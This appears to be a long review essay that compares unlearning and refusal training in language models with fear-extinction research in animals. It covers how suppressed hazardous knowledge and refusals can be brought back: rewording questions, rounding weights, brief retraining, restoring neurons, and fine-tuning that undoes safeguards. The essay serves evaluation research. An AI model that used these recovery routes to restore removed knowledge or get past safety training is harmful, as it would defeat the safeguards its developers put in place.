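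Shone and Dunlap tested 23 models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. When the models had to choose A, B, C or D, some were right only about 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each answer. 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on more than half of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

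This part of the study uses only the model's outputs, so it is a test in a changed format. It also needs a comparison model, because a model with no knowledge of the subject may still favour an answer for its wording. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored at chance on biology questions without listed options, which suggests that this effect is small, though the cybersecurity questions could contain more clues to the answers.

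Each model has about 460,000 neurons, the individual units whose activity the layers compute. In several models, returning only a few dozen neurons, about one in ten thousand, to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), the same researchers found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of 18 facts, it took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 新智元. The few dozen neurons are therefore more likely to have been blocking the knowledge behind the restored answers than holding all of it.

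### Disruption by topic and blocking near the output

Shone and Dunlap found that unlearning hid the answers in two ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity works like the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off. Such text disrupts the model's internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary multiple-choice test worked this way. RMU does something similar by design.

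In the other mechanism, the answer seems to form about halfway through the layers, and later layers suppress it just before the output. Models treated with gradient ascent, negative preference optimization, SimNPO and TAR showed this pattern. Neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times more active, and hundreds of times more active with TAR. Such a crude change would help explain why gradient ascent so often damages a model's general abilities.

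The most persuasive experiment tested two more unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT. Unlearning had shifted the models' internal activity on cybersecurity questions in one overall direction. When the researchers removed that shift, the correct answer ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%. Removing a single shift can't supply the answers to hundreds of different questions, so most of those answers must have come from the treated models.

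This resembles the finding that silencing extinction neurons brings fear back, though the parallel is an inference. It also agrees with earlier work by Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024). In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, they restored activity and weights in two unlearned language models with about 7 billion weights each. Their results suggested that unlearning had disturbed how the models retrieve facts but left the stored facts largely in place.

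### A restoration test that the comparison model also fails

Restoration can also suggest suppression where there is none. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods for making an image classifier forget a class. The classifier had been trained first on a large general collection of pictures, then to sort images into ten classes. In one experiment the class to forget was birds, and after most of the methods the classifier recognised none.

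Jang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks internal activity into many features, to find features specific to birds. For each picture of a bird, they changed these features in the treated classifier according to

new value = treated value + α × (original value − treated value)

and let the later layers finish. With eight of the 12 methods, accuracy on birds rose above 80% in at least one of the three layers they tried. They concluded that most methods only suppress what they are meant to delete.

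But one of the eight methods was to retrain the general-purpose model without any pictures of birds. The resulting classifier had never learned the bird class, yet restoration still raised its accuracy from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to what the model had learned about birds in its earlier, general training. They may be right, but then the other methods' high scores are weak evidence of what those methods left behind. Each treated classifier would have to be easier to restore than the retrained one to show that its treatment had left some of the bird class in place.

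The size of the change is another reason for doubt. With α = 1, the formula gives each feature its value in the original model, but Jang and colleagues used α = 10. If a feature is at 1 in the original model and 0.2 in the treated one, its new value is 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.2. Activity that extreme might make even a classifier that has learned nothing about birds choose the bird class, because the activity is unlike that of the other nine classes.

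A failed restoration can be just as misleading. For one method, EU-K, restoration stayed at 0% in every layer, and Jang and colleagues consider this effective deletion. EU-K, as Shashwat Goel and colleagues described it in 2022, retrains a network's last few layers from scratch and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. If the researchers tried to restore the features in one of those earlier layers, the treated and original values would be equal, so the formula would add nothing. The test would then fail however much that layer still represented about birds.

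### Separating the fact from the ability to express it

Moving activity from one model into another, known as activation patching, can leave it unclear which model a fact came from. *TULIP* (2026), a layer-by-layer study of unlearning, gives an example from a well-known experiment on factual recall. Researchers scrambled a model's representation of "The Space Needle", then restored activity from a normal run one layer at a time to see when the answer "Seattle" returned. But the model had already learned where the Space Needle was, so its later layers might have completed the fact themselves. The answer's return therefore did not prove that the restored activity contained the fact.

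*TULIP* avoided this by moving activity into a model that had never learned the fact. Beyond a certain layer, this model turned the activity into the right answer as well as the original did. The paper infers that a model first forms the fact and then reads it out, and that reading out is a general skill, so there is no reason for unlearning to remove it. The boundary between the two stages varied widely between inputs.

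Late activity from the original model may therefore supply the answer to any competent model. A restoration is stronger evidence when it uses activity from before the fact has formed, or when it only cancels a change, as in the experiment with K-FADE and CUT. In either case, the tester should apply the same restoration to a comparison model, which should gain much less if the treated model retains the fact.

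Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, score unlearning by comparing the original model, the treated model and one trained only on the material to keep. They measure how much of the forgotten knowledge patching can recover. The score counts only the names and other specific details in an answer, because a model can predict the surrounding phrases whether or not it stores the fact.

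### Predicting which models will recover

Internal traces matter to a developer mainly if they are connected with what happens later. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tested that connection on 398 models treated with eight methods meant to make them forget some of TOFU's invented authors. Their measure, J-Access, uses the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap also used. The lens estimates how a small change in a middle layer affects a later one on average, then uses this estimate to translate the middle layer's activity into scores for every word the model could produce.

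Song and colleagues gave each model questions that pointed to a forgotten author without naming them. They kept only the questions that the model answered without giving the name, and counted how often part of the name was among the ten highest-scoring words inside the network. They scaled the final score so that the original model gets 1 and a comparison model that had never learned about these authors gets 0. To take invented figures, if part of the name was among the ten words for 60% of the questions in the original model, 10% in the comparison model and 45% in the treated model, the treated model's score would be (45 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.70.

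The actual median was 0.69, and 85% of the models had more of this hidden access than the comparison model. Song and colleagues then retrained some of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others, giving the comparison model the same retraining. Models with higher scores tended to recover more, but the rank correlation was only 0.35, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by score exactly matched ranking them by recovery. The score better predicted how fast they recovered, with a correlation of −0.70 between the score and the number of retraining steps needed.

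The score's correlation with the amount of recovery fell to 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, where a developer would most need a warning. For individual facts, the score was barely better than chance. Given one fact that returned and one that didn't, it identified the right one 50.4% of the time. Song and colleagues suggest that retraining reopens a route shared by all the facts, so traces of a single fact are a poor guide to whether it will return. This fits the evidence from retraining on related material, which also points to a shared block.

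They also compared J-Access with Lee, Kim and Jo's patching score, on which a value near 1 indicates deep deletion. The table gives some results for models chosen for their high or low patching scores, and for one group trained to prefer answers like "I don't know".

| Treatment | Patching score | J-Access | Forgotten answers that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retention term, deep | 0.97 | 0.09 | 2.5% |
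| Gradient ascent with a retention term, shallow | 0.34 | 0.62 | 80.0% |
| RMU, deep | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.0% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.17 | 0.59 | 69.5% |
| Preference for "I don't know" | 0.81 | 0.15 | 2.0% |

The same method can evidently leave a model close to its original state or far from it, depending on the settings. The gradient-ascent models with deep deletion are among the better candidates for removal rather than suppression, because they scored well on both internal measures, recovered little and kept a general-ability score of 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the shallow ones. But their target was facts planted by fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger had already found can be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Song and colleagues also found that J-Access became unreliable once they trained models to lower it.

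### Refusal training from the inside

For refusal training, internal evidence is especially useful because no natural comparison model exists. In 2023, Samyak Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small networks on artificial tasks, so they knew in advance which abilities to look for. Fine-tuning usually added what they called a wrapper, a small change that altered the output but left the earlier ability in place. They could still find the ability inside the networks, and a little further training revived it.

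In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues tested a more realistic case by training a GPT-2 model to prefer harmless text to toxic text. The parts of the network that promoted toxic words hardly changed. The training had shifted the model's activity to bypass them, and a small internal adjustment made the model toxic again. Yushi Yang and colleagues later found that reduced activity in the most toxic neurons explained only part of the improvement, and that many small changes elsewhere also contributed. The block may therefore be more spread out than it first appeared, but the finding that the toxic parts survived still holds.

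Also in 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compared chat models with the pretrained models behind them. Their predictions for harmful answers differed mostly in the first few tokens and were much more alike after that. Refusal training had mainly changed how the chat models began an answer, and they could still continue a harmful one. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found something similar in unlearning, where treated models could usually complete a forgotten name when given the start of the sentence.

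Other researchers have looked for the parts of a network that produce refusals. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that about 5% of neurons are "safety neurons". Patching their activity alone restored over 90% of safety performance on several benchmarks without affecting general ability. This shows that a small part of the network can produce most of the safety performance that training added. It doesn't show whether training also removed anything, and testing that would require undoing the change in the safety-trained model. The neurons important for safety overlapped heavily with those important for helpfulness, though the two needed different patterns of activity. The neurons behind refusals are therefore not a separate group, unlike the labelled cells in Lacagnina and colleagues' mice.

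*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* finds that safety neurons make up less than 1% of all parameters and sit mostly in the attention layers, which move information between words. This percentage is a share of weights, so it is not directly comparable with the first study's, which is a share of neurons. The second study also found that the safety neurons differ between languages. If so, refusals learned in English may depend on neurons that are less important in Hindi, which would provide a physical basis for renewal across languages. Researchers could check this by training a model to refuse in one language only, then testing whether refusals carry over better to languages that share more of these neurons.

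## Judging the results

In an invented example, a model scores 65% on a four-option test before unlearning and 27% after it, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A tester then changes the format of the questions or retrains the model a little, and the score rises to 50%. The model has regained 23 of the 38 points it lost, a recovery fraction of 0.61. It may still have kept none of the original knowledge through unlearning, and it might have kept all of it even if the score had stayed at 27%.

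### Recoveries without a memory

A new format could produce that 50% just by letting the model rule out two of the three wrong answers. This could happen if the tester turns the questions into sentences to complete and some wrong options don't fit the grammar. A model never trained on the subject would then score 50% too.

Leaked answers can also inflate the recovery fraction. If the retraining text contains the answers to 20 of the 200 test questions and the model learns all 20, its score rises by about 7 points, and the leak alone produces a recovery fraction of 0.19. General learning ability can have the same effect, as it did when filtered protein models caught up on viruses they had never seen. In all these cases, a comparison model should gain about as much from the same test, so running one reveals the problem.

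A repaired answer format is harder to detect. Suppose unlearning leaves the model unable to reply with a letter, so it scores 0%. A few steps of retraining on any multiple-choice questions teach it to pick a letter again, and it then scores 25% by guessing. The recovery fraction is 25/65, or 0.38, even though the model has recovered no knowledge. An ordinary comparison model wouldn't reveal this, because it never lost the ability to reply with a letter. The tester would have to put a copy of the comparison model through the same unlearning and then test that copy. Control rats often go through extinction for the same reason.

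### When the target stays away

A model will not relearn the target if it can no longer learn anything, or if the tester stops retraining too early or sets the learning rate too low.

The tester may also have missed the one context in which the behaviour returns. Some drugs, given just after an animal recalls a memory, seem to erase the memory. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* (Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues, 2019) cites animal experiments in which the memory came back when the animals received the same drug again before the test. The drugged state had apparently become a context, and few experimenters would have thought to test it.

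Developers can also train a model to pass a particular test. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two methods meant to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. Both had worked in their designers' own tests, but small changes to the fine-tuning, such as a different random seed, order of examples or learning rate, could undo the safeguards. Newer internal measures can be defeated in the same way, as Song and colleagues found with J-Access and Rupa and Andy found with their probe.

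A tester can check a test by running it on a model that certainly retains the target behaviour. The tester could make such a model by suppressing the behaviour with a LoRA adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged. If the test can't recover the behaviour from that model, its failure on the safety-tuned model is little evidence that the behaviour was removed. This check is a proposal, but animal researchers have had good reason to want a similar one.

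### Extinction in infant rats

In 2007, Jee Hyun Kim and Rick Richardson reported that rats about 17 days old showed neither renewal nor reinstatement, although slightly older rats showed both. Gogolla and colleagues (2009), in *Perineuronal Nets Protect Fear Memories from Erasure*, made a similar claim for young mice and proposed a mechanism. Perineuronal nets are meshes of proteins and sugars around certain neurons, and in the amygdala they form at about the age when fear starts to survive extinction. When the researchers dissolved the nets in adult mice, extinction could also erase any fear the mice learned afterwards.

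The experiment with the nets makes this more than a null result, because it prevented the relapse that would normally have occurred. But the evidence of erasure was still that fear didn't return, and other researchers doubted that the usual tests worked on infants.

Infant rats are poor at telling places apart by sight but much better by smell. Revillo, Trebucq and colleagues, in *Reinstatement of an extinguished fear conditioned response in infant rats* (2015), therefore added an odour to the chambers. Their 17-day-old rats heard a tone with a shock six times, went through extinction, and received a single mild shock the next day. Fear of the tone came back in these rats, but not in rats whose chambers had no odour or in a control group that had received the tones and shocks separately. In rats a week older, the fear came back even without the odour.

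So the earlier null results may have come from a test that suited older rats better than infants. However, the odour appeared to help the rats learn the fear, as well as making the test more sensitive. When Revillo and colleagues used two pairings instead of six, rats in odourless chambers showed no sign of having learned the fear, so there was no learned fear to restore.

Kim's group later offered a different explanation, the sex of the animals. Most studies that found no return of fear had used only males, while those that found it had used females or both sexes. Park, Ganella and Kim, in *Juvenile female rats, but not male rats, show renewal* (2017), gave 18-day-old rats three pairings of a noise with a shock, then 60 presentations of the noise alone. Females later showed renewal, reinstatement and spontaneous recovery, and males showed none of them, although both sexes had learned and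 lost the fear equally well. In the reinstatement test, males given a reminder shock froze 31% of the time before the noise began, compared with 6% for males not given one, so the shock clearly had some effect. But the noise itself frightened them no more than it did the other males.

The renewal experiment had only eight and seven males in the groups it compared, against 11 and 14 females, so it could have missed a modest effect in males. That can't explain the results of the other two experiments, where the numbers were similar. Park and colleagues point out that the odour studies on reinstatement and spontaneous recovery mixed the sexes and probably had only four to six of each per group, too few to show whether infant males relapse in a scented chamber.

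Older animals can also fail to show one form of return while still being afraid. Short, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf*, found that a reminder shock brought fear back in three-month-old mice but not in 11-month-old mice living in standard cages. Yet the older mice froze more than the young ones during extinction and at the final test. Researchers measure reinstatement by comparing animals that got the shock with animals that didn't, and animals that are already frightened have less room to show a difference. Older males that had a running wheel for three months did show reinstatement, though only four of them received the shock.

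Damage to the brain can remove one form of return and spare others. In 1995, Bouton and two colleagues cut a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus with other regions. The rats no longer showed reinstatement, but they still showed renewal and spontaneous recovery. Anyone who had tested only reinstatement could have concluded that the fear was gone. (The hippocampus doesn't seem to explain the infants, however. Malik, Park and Kim (2023), in *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents*, describe an experiment that silenced parts of it during extinction. Females still showed renewal and males still didn't.)

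A network could show no sign of the target behaviour however the prompt is reworded and still produce it after someone rounds the network's weights, since rewording changes only the input and rounding changes the network itself.

### A reminder before extinction

The best-known claim of erasure in adults rests on a small change in the timing of extinction. According to the theory of reconsolidation, recalling a memory makes it changeable for some hours before the brain stores it again. In 2009, Marie Monfils and colleagues presented the tone once to rats that feared it, waited, and then ran extinction while the memory was supposedly still changeable. The fear did not return after a month, in a different context or after unsignalled shocks, whereas after ordinary extinction it returned in all three cases.

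Schiller, Monfils and colleagues reported the same in people in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* (2010). Volunteers learned that a coloured square sometimes brought a shock. The next day, one group saw the square once as a reminder and had extinction training ten minutes later, a second had the training six hours after the reminder, and a third had it with no reminder. On the third day, fear returned in all but the ten-minute group. A year later, the members of that group who returned for testing still resisted reinstatement.

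The result attracted great interest, partly because it suggested a drug-free treatment for trauma. It also influenced theory. Gershman and colleagues tried to explain it with their model of hidden causes. In the model, the single reminder makes the old cause more likely to be active again, so extinction changes the old association instead of creating a new one.

Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, repeated the main comparison with 62 people per group, after registering the plan in advance. Their measure was the extra sweating response to the threatening square compared with a safe one, scaled by each person's response to shock:

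| Group | End of extinction | Next day | After later re-extinction | After unsignalled shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder, then extinction | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Extinction only | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Fear returned in both groups, if anything slightly more in the group that got the reminder. The study was large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a benefit the size of the average in earlier human experiments.

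While preparing the replication, the researchers found that the original study's stated rules for excluding participants didn't match its actual exclusions. According to a 2018 addendum, the experimenters had judged each person's recordings by eye. Even under the corrected rules, three included participants should have been excluded and nine excluded participants should have been included. Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) reanalysed the original data and could mostly reproduce the first experiment's results with the original exclusions. But when they applied any exclusion rule consistently, fear returned to a very similar degree with and without the reminder.

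Other evidence is mixed but mostly unfavourable. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* reports that only a minority of later studies replicated the effect. *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size* found no benefit of the reminder, with or without the exclusion rules from the addendum. A 2016 meta-analysis cited by Chalkia and colleagues found a small to moderate benefit in humans and no significant benefit for fear in animals, and larger effects tended to come from smaller studies. The favourable evidence includes *Disruption of Memory Reconsolidation Erases a Fear Memory Trace*, which tested relearning in 19 people after 18 months by pairing the cue with four more shocks. Both of its groups had once learned the fear, so the test can show that one group relearned less than the other, but not that anyone relearned as slowly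 as a person learning the fear for the first time.

The exclusions are a warning for anyone who tests networks. A researcher may be tempted to drop a run in which the unlearning "didn't take" or the retraining went wrong, and since a typical study has only a handful of runs, dropping one can create the result. Researchers should set the rules for dropping runs before they start and report the dropped runs in the paper.

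Defenders of the reminder effect often say that the failed replications didn't meet its boundary conditions. *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* argues, for example, that the reminder must first make the memory unstable. This may be right, since older and stronger memories do seem to need longer reminders. But Vaverková, Milton and Merlo (2020), who are sympathetic to the theory, warn in *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence* that no result could count against the theory without a separate sign of instability in the brain. Researchers conclude that the reminder destabilised the memory if a later treatment weakens it, and that some boundary condition wasn't met if the treatment doesn't.

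Claims about networks can be untestable in the same way. A critic can always say that the target behaviour is still there and nobody has found the right prompt, while a developer whose method fails can say that the attacker trained for too long. To make either claim testable, the person making it has to state how much data, how many training steps and which settings it covers. Qi and colleagues urged developers of safeguards to state these conditions.

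### Extinction beyond zero

In 2013, Matthew Lattal and Marcelo Wood made a more general objection to concluding that a memory has been erased because the response doesn't return. A treatment that seems to erase a memory may only have made extinction unusually strong. The response can't fall below zero, but extinction learning can continue after the response has stopped, as Pavlov had already noticed.

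In the earlier example of extinction in a new chamber, the tone ended with a strength of 0.42 and the chamber with −0.41. If a delay halves the chamber's strength, the rat expects about 0.22 of a shock when it hears the tone, and it may freeze. Suppose instead that some treatment had taken the chamber to −0.85. Halving that leaves the total just below zero, so the rat doesn't freeze, even though the tone's strength is still 0.42.

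Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the chamber's value wouldn't fall to −0.85, because learning stops once the rat expects nothing. Gradient ascent on a language model has no such stopping point, so the objection may matter more for networks than for rats. Testers can detect the problem from scores well below chance. If a treated model reliably gets 10% on four-option questions, it is probably recognising the right answers well enough to avoid them, and a tester should treat that as evidence of retention.

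The internal signs of learning can also disappear while some of the learning remains. *Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure of its behavioral and synaptic expression* reports that a long-term memory in the sea slug *Aplysia* could return after both the behaviour and the matching synaptic changes had gone. The paper concludes that treatments thought to delete memories probably impair their expression instead. This is a reason not to treat a probe's failure to find a learned behaviour in a network as proof that the behaviour has been removed.

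### From recovery to suppression, premise by premise

The argument that a recovery shows suppression can be set out in four premises:

1. After the test, the treated model shows the target.
2. A comparison model gains less from the same test.
3. The gap is larger than repeat runs would produce by chance.
4. The only relevant difference between the two models is that one of them once learned the target.

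If all four hold, the treated model must have kept something from learning the target.

Scoring determines whether the target behaviour is detected, and a judge that rewards fluent or plausible answers can get this wrong. Measuring the gap between models requires a comparison model, which many studies lack. Repeating the runs is an easy way to account for chance, but few researchers do this with large models.

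The last premise is the weakest. In Lee, Foote and colleagues' language experiment, for instance, the original model had also been trained on twice as much text as the model never trained on Korean. Safety fine-tuning is another difference, unless the comparison model has also had it. A careful tester can reduce these differences but not eliminate them all, so a small gap is weak evidence, much weaker than a large one.

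Without a comparison model, a behaviour's return shows that it was suppressed only if the test couldn't have supplied the behaviour itself. Rounding the weights meets this condition almost by definition, but retraining on the behaviour clearly doesn't. Refusal training has no natural comparison model, so the evidence on it has to come mostly from changing the context and from looking inside the network.

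Even a sound argument establishes only that the model kept something of what it learned. It doesn't establish that the memory is intact but inhibited, because a network can show savings (faster relearning) without any inhibitor.

Vaverková and colleagues describe a model by James Kehoe in which learning connects the cue to an intermediate unit, X, and X to the response. Extinction weakens the link from the cue to X and leaves the link from X to the response largely alone. They don't discuss what this implies for relearning speed, but a small calculation shows it. Let the response be the product of the two links, and train both links by gradient descent until the response reaches 0.9. (The learning rate is 0.2, the desired response is 1 and the loss is half the squared error.)

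| | Cue to X | X to response | Response | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After extinction | 0.0125 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 9 |
| Never trained | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 17 |

The extinguished network has savings of 0.47, although both of its links are positive and nothing in it opposes the response. Extinction removed most of the first link. The second link remains, which helps the network relearn the response but can't produce it alone.

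An inhibited memory and leftover structure should give different patterns of results. If the target behaviour is inhibited, disturbing the inhibition should bring it back without any reteaching, as rounding often does. If only part of a path remains, the behaviour should stay absent until someone reteaches it, then return unusually fast. Both count as suppression, but only in the first case is the behaviour suppressed in the everyday sense.

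A model could also keep part of a learned behaviour, as animals seem to. In Park and colleagues' renewal experiment, the females' fear returned after extinction, but stayed below that of females that had had no extinction. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* cites such partial recoveries, and signs that extinction weakens some of the synapses involved, as evidence that extinction partly rewrites the original memory as well as adding a new one. *Is extinction of fear erasure or inhibition?* (2006) suggests that the balance between the two depends on timing. The process that reverses a newly strengthened synapse works only for minutes to an hour after learning, which would explain why very early extinction looked most like erasure.

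Suppression and removal are best understood as the ends of a scale, and a model's place on it can depend on the test. Lee, Foote and colleagues' copied model was close to removal when judged by its outputs, but far from it when judged by how quickly it relearned. Evaluators should therefore report the result of each test separately, because an average would hide such differences.

### Two models with the same score

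Two groups can do equally badly on a test for different reasons, and a second test can sometimes distinguish those reasons. In *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans*, Fernández, Bavassi and colleagues (2016) had students memorise five pairs of nonsense syllables. The next day, two groups learned a list of 14 invented words, one group five minutes after a reminder of the syllables and the other without a reminder. On the third day, both groups recalled the syllables worse than students who had not learned the invented words.

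The researchers then asked the students to recall the invented words. Recalling one set of items can briefly block recall of a related set, so an intact memory of the syllables should have made the words harder to recall. Students who had received no reminder made more mistakes on the words than students who had never learned any syllables, but students who had received the reminder did not. Fernández and colleagues conclude that only the reminder group's memory of the syllables was damaged, and that the other group just had trouble retrieving it. This conclusion is tentative because each group had 13 students and the inference depends on intact memories reliably causing this interference, but the method is good.

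The following example, with invented figures, applies the same idea to networks. A model scores 65% on 400 four-option questions. Two developers each treat a copy of it, and both treated models then score 27%. A comparison model that never learned the facts scores 26%. The tester runs each test on fresh copies of both treated models and the comparison model. The original model still scores 65% in each changed condition, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The figures in brackets are recovery fractions or, in the last row, savings.

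| Test | Model A | Model B | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual questions | 27% | 27% | 26% |
| Document to continue instead of a chat | 46% (0.50) | 28% (0.03) | 27% (0.03) |
| 100 steps on unrelated text | 50% (0.61) | 28% (0.03) | 27% (0.03) |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 57% (0.79) | 26% (−0.03) | 26% (0.00) |
| Retraining on half the facts, testing on the rest | 61% (0.89) | 31% (0.11) | 30% (0.10) |
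| A few dozen neurons restored | 52% (0.66) | 27% (0.00) | 26% (0.00) |
| Steps of full reteaching needed to reach 60% | 32 (0.92) | 340 (0.15) | 400 |

A score of 27% on 400 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points from chance alone. The test on half the facts has only 200 questions, so its standard error is larger. Differences of a point or two are therefore not evidence of a real effect.

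The results indicate that fine-tuning suppressed what Model A had learned rather than removing it. The change from chat to document format would almost have been enough evidence on its own. Neither that test nor the rounding taught the model anything, yet they restored half or more of what it had lost, while the comparison model hardly changed. Retraining on half the facts also restored most of the others, so a single mechanism probably suppresses them all.

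Model B is harder to judge. No test short of full reteaching distinguishes it from the model that never learned the facts. In reteaching, Model B needed 60 fewer steps, a savings of 0.15, but two runs of the same model might differ by that much by chance. If five repeats put Model B between 310 and 370 steps and the comparison model between 360 and 440, a small remainder of the original learning would be a better explanation than chance. Under the settings tested, fine-tuning seems to have come close to removing the facts from Model B, though it may have left a little that helps with relearning.

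That verdict assumes Model B's ability to learn is undamaged. Suppose the tester now teaches both models a set of new, unrelated facts, chosen to be as hard as the originals. The comparison model again needs 400 steps, but Model B needs 600. If Model B learns everything that slowly, it should have needed about 600 steps for the target as well, but it needed only 340. Its savings would be 0.43 when measured against 600. This adjustment is rough, because the damage may not slow all learning equally, but it would change the verdict from near-removal to probable retention.

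No published study appears to have run this whole series on one model. In 2024, Aengus Lynch and colleagues came fairly close with a model that Microsoft researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They tried jailbreaks, other languages, hints in the prompt, retraining and probes, and found that the model still answered questions about the books about as well as the original. But they didn't round the weights, and they had no comparison model that had never read about Harry Potter. Song and colleagues had a comparison model of this kind and hundreds of treated models, but concentrated on internal measures and retraining on part of the target. Running the full series on a small open model with planted facts would take little computing power.

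## Training that makes the target harder to bring back

A developer can make a target harder to bring back by suppressing it more firmly or by removing more of it. Both lower the recovery fraction. But if the treated model relearns the target more slowly than the comparison model, the training has added resistance, which may hide what is left of the original learning. Animal researchers have tried for decades to prevent extinguished fear from returning, and it is also often unclear whether their methods suppress the fear more firmly or remove more of it.

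### Extinction in several places

Gunther and colleagues (1998), in *Conducting exposure treatment in multiple contexts can prevent relapse*, taught rats to fear a cue in one context and then ran extinction in either one other context or three. When tested with the cue in a new, neutral context, the rats that had extinction in three contexts showed less fear. In a second experiment, all the rats had extinction in three contexts, but those that had first learned the fear in three contexts showed more fear at the test than those that had learned it in one. Chao and McConnell cite later studies with the same two results. The second result is discouraging for training meant to keep knowledge from pretraining from returning, since a well-known fact may appear in thousands of different documents.

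Paskewitz and colleagues point out that the Rescorla–Wagner rule can explain the benefit. In the earlier example of a tone that starts at V = 1, extinction in a chamber as noticeable as the tone stops when the tone reaches 0.5. In a second new chamber, the rat starts out expecting 0.5, so the tone falls to 0.25, and a third new chamber takes it to 0.125. If this is right, varying the context removes more of the original learning.

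The evidence doesn't fit that explanation very well. Bouton, García Gutiérrez and colleagues (2006) ran three similar experiments and put their conclusion in the title, *Extinction in multiple contexts does not necessarily make extinction less vulnerable to relapse*. Their rats showed more fear during extinction when the context kept changing.

In *Multiple-context extinction strengthens fear suppression through hippocampal dopamine D2R-dependent memory updating*, Hammerman, Penna and colleagues (2026) trained mice to fear a tone in chamber A. They then played the tone without shocks on three days, either always in chamber B or in chambers B, C and D. Two days later, the mice that had heard it in three chambers froze less than the others in chambers they had never seen. In chamber A, where they had learned the fear, both groups froze equally. Extinction in several chambers also did not prevent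 reinstatement or spontaneous recovery.

The Rescorla–Wagner calculation predicts less fear in chamber A too, because the tone itself should have lost strength. Bouton's account fits the mouse results better. The mice seem to have carried what they learned during extinction over to new places while keeping the original learning intact. The nearest equivalents for language models are paraphrasing the material before unlearning and training refusals on varied answers. By analogy, testers should test both methods in the format where the model first learned the target.

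### More trials, and shocks without the cue

James Denniston and colleagues reported in 2003 that rats showed less renewal after 800 extinction trials than after 160. In 2013, Mario Laborda and Ralph Miller found that combining very long extinction with extinction in several contexts worked better than either did alone.

The simplest form of the Rescorla–Wagner rule does not explain why 800 trials would work better than 160, because learning stops once the rat expects nothing. But the chamber's safety signal may fade between sessions, as Paskewitz and colleagues assume in explaining spontaneous recovery. In the earlier example, extinction left the tone at 0.42 and the chamber at −0.41. If the chamber's value halves overnight, the rat expects about 0.21 the next day, and more extinction lowers the tone's value to about 0.31. Repeating this over many days would wear away the association. But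 extra trials could instead strengthen the inhibition, and a weaker renewal effect is compatible with either explanation.

Paskewitz and colleagues also discuss how presenting shocks without the tone during extinction reduces renewal and slows later relearning of the fear. In their model, these shocks stop the chamber from becoming a safety signal, so the tone loses more of its own association with shock. Refusal training may already include something similar, though this is an inference. If developers mix in harmless requests with helpful answers in the same chat format, the model can't learn to refuse based on the format alone, so training has to change how it responds to the harmful requests themselves.

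### Sudden and gradual change

The hidden-cause model of Gershman and colleagues is a reason to change the outcome slowly. In it, an animal alters an old memory only to the extent that it attributes new events to the same cause as before. Before the outcome arrives, each old cause has a weight equal to the sum of 1/(time since the trial) over the earlier trials attributed to it, and a new cause has a small fixed weight, α. When the outcome arrives, the animal multiplies each weight by how well that cause predicts it.

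For example, suppose a rat has had three pairings of a tone and a shock, one, two and three time units ago. The old cause has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83. With α = 0.1, the chance that a new cause is at work starts at about 5%. The old cause predicts a shock of 0.83, and a new cause predicts 0. (The outcomes vary around these predictions with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the calculation ignores how well each cause predicts the tone itself.)

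| Next outcome | Chance that a new cause is at work |
|---|---|
| No shock | 71% |
| A weaker shock of 0.6 | 1% |

The old association falls by about the same amount on this trial in both cases, because the weaker shock produces a smaller error but almost all of it is assigned to the old cause. On a second trial without a shock, however, the chance that the old cause is at work drops to about 6%, so the old association hardly changes any further. If the shock instead keeps shrinking in small steps, every step weakens the old association.

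Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tested this by making shocks rarer instead of weaker. Rats learned to fear a tone after it was paired with a shock three times, and heard it 24 more times the next day. The standard group got no shocks that day. The gradual group got five, at growing intervals, with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. A control group also got five, but at shrinking intervals. The last nine tones came without shocks for all three groups. In one experiment, the researchers then tested the rats after 30 days. In another, they tested them after two shocks without the tone. The table gives the percentage of time the rats spent freezing.

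| Group | End of extinction | After 30 days | End of extinction (second experiment) | After reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Gradual | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Shrinking intervals | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

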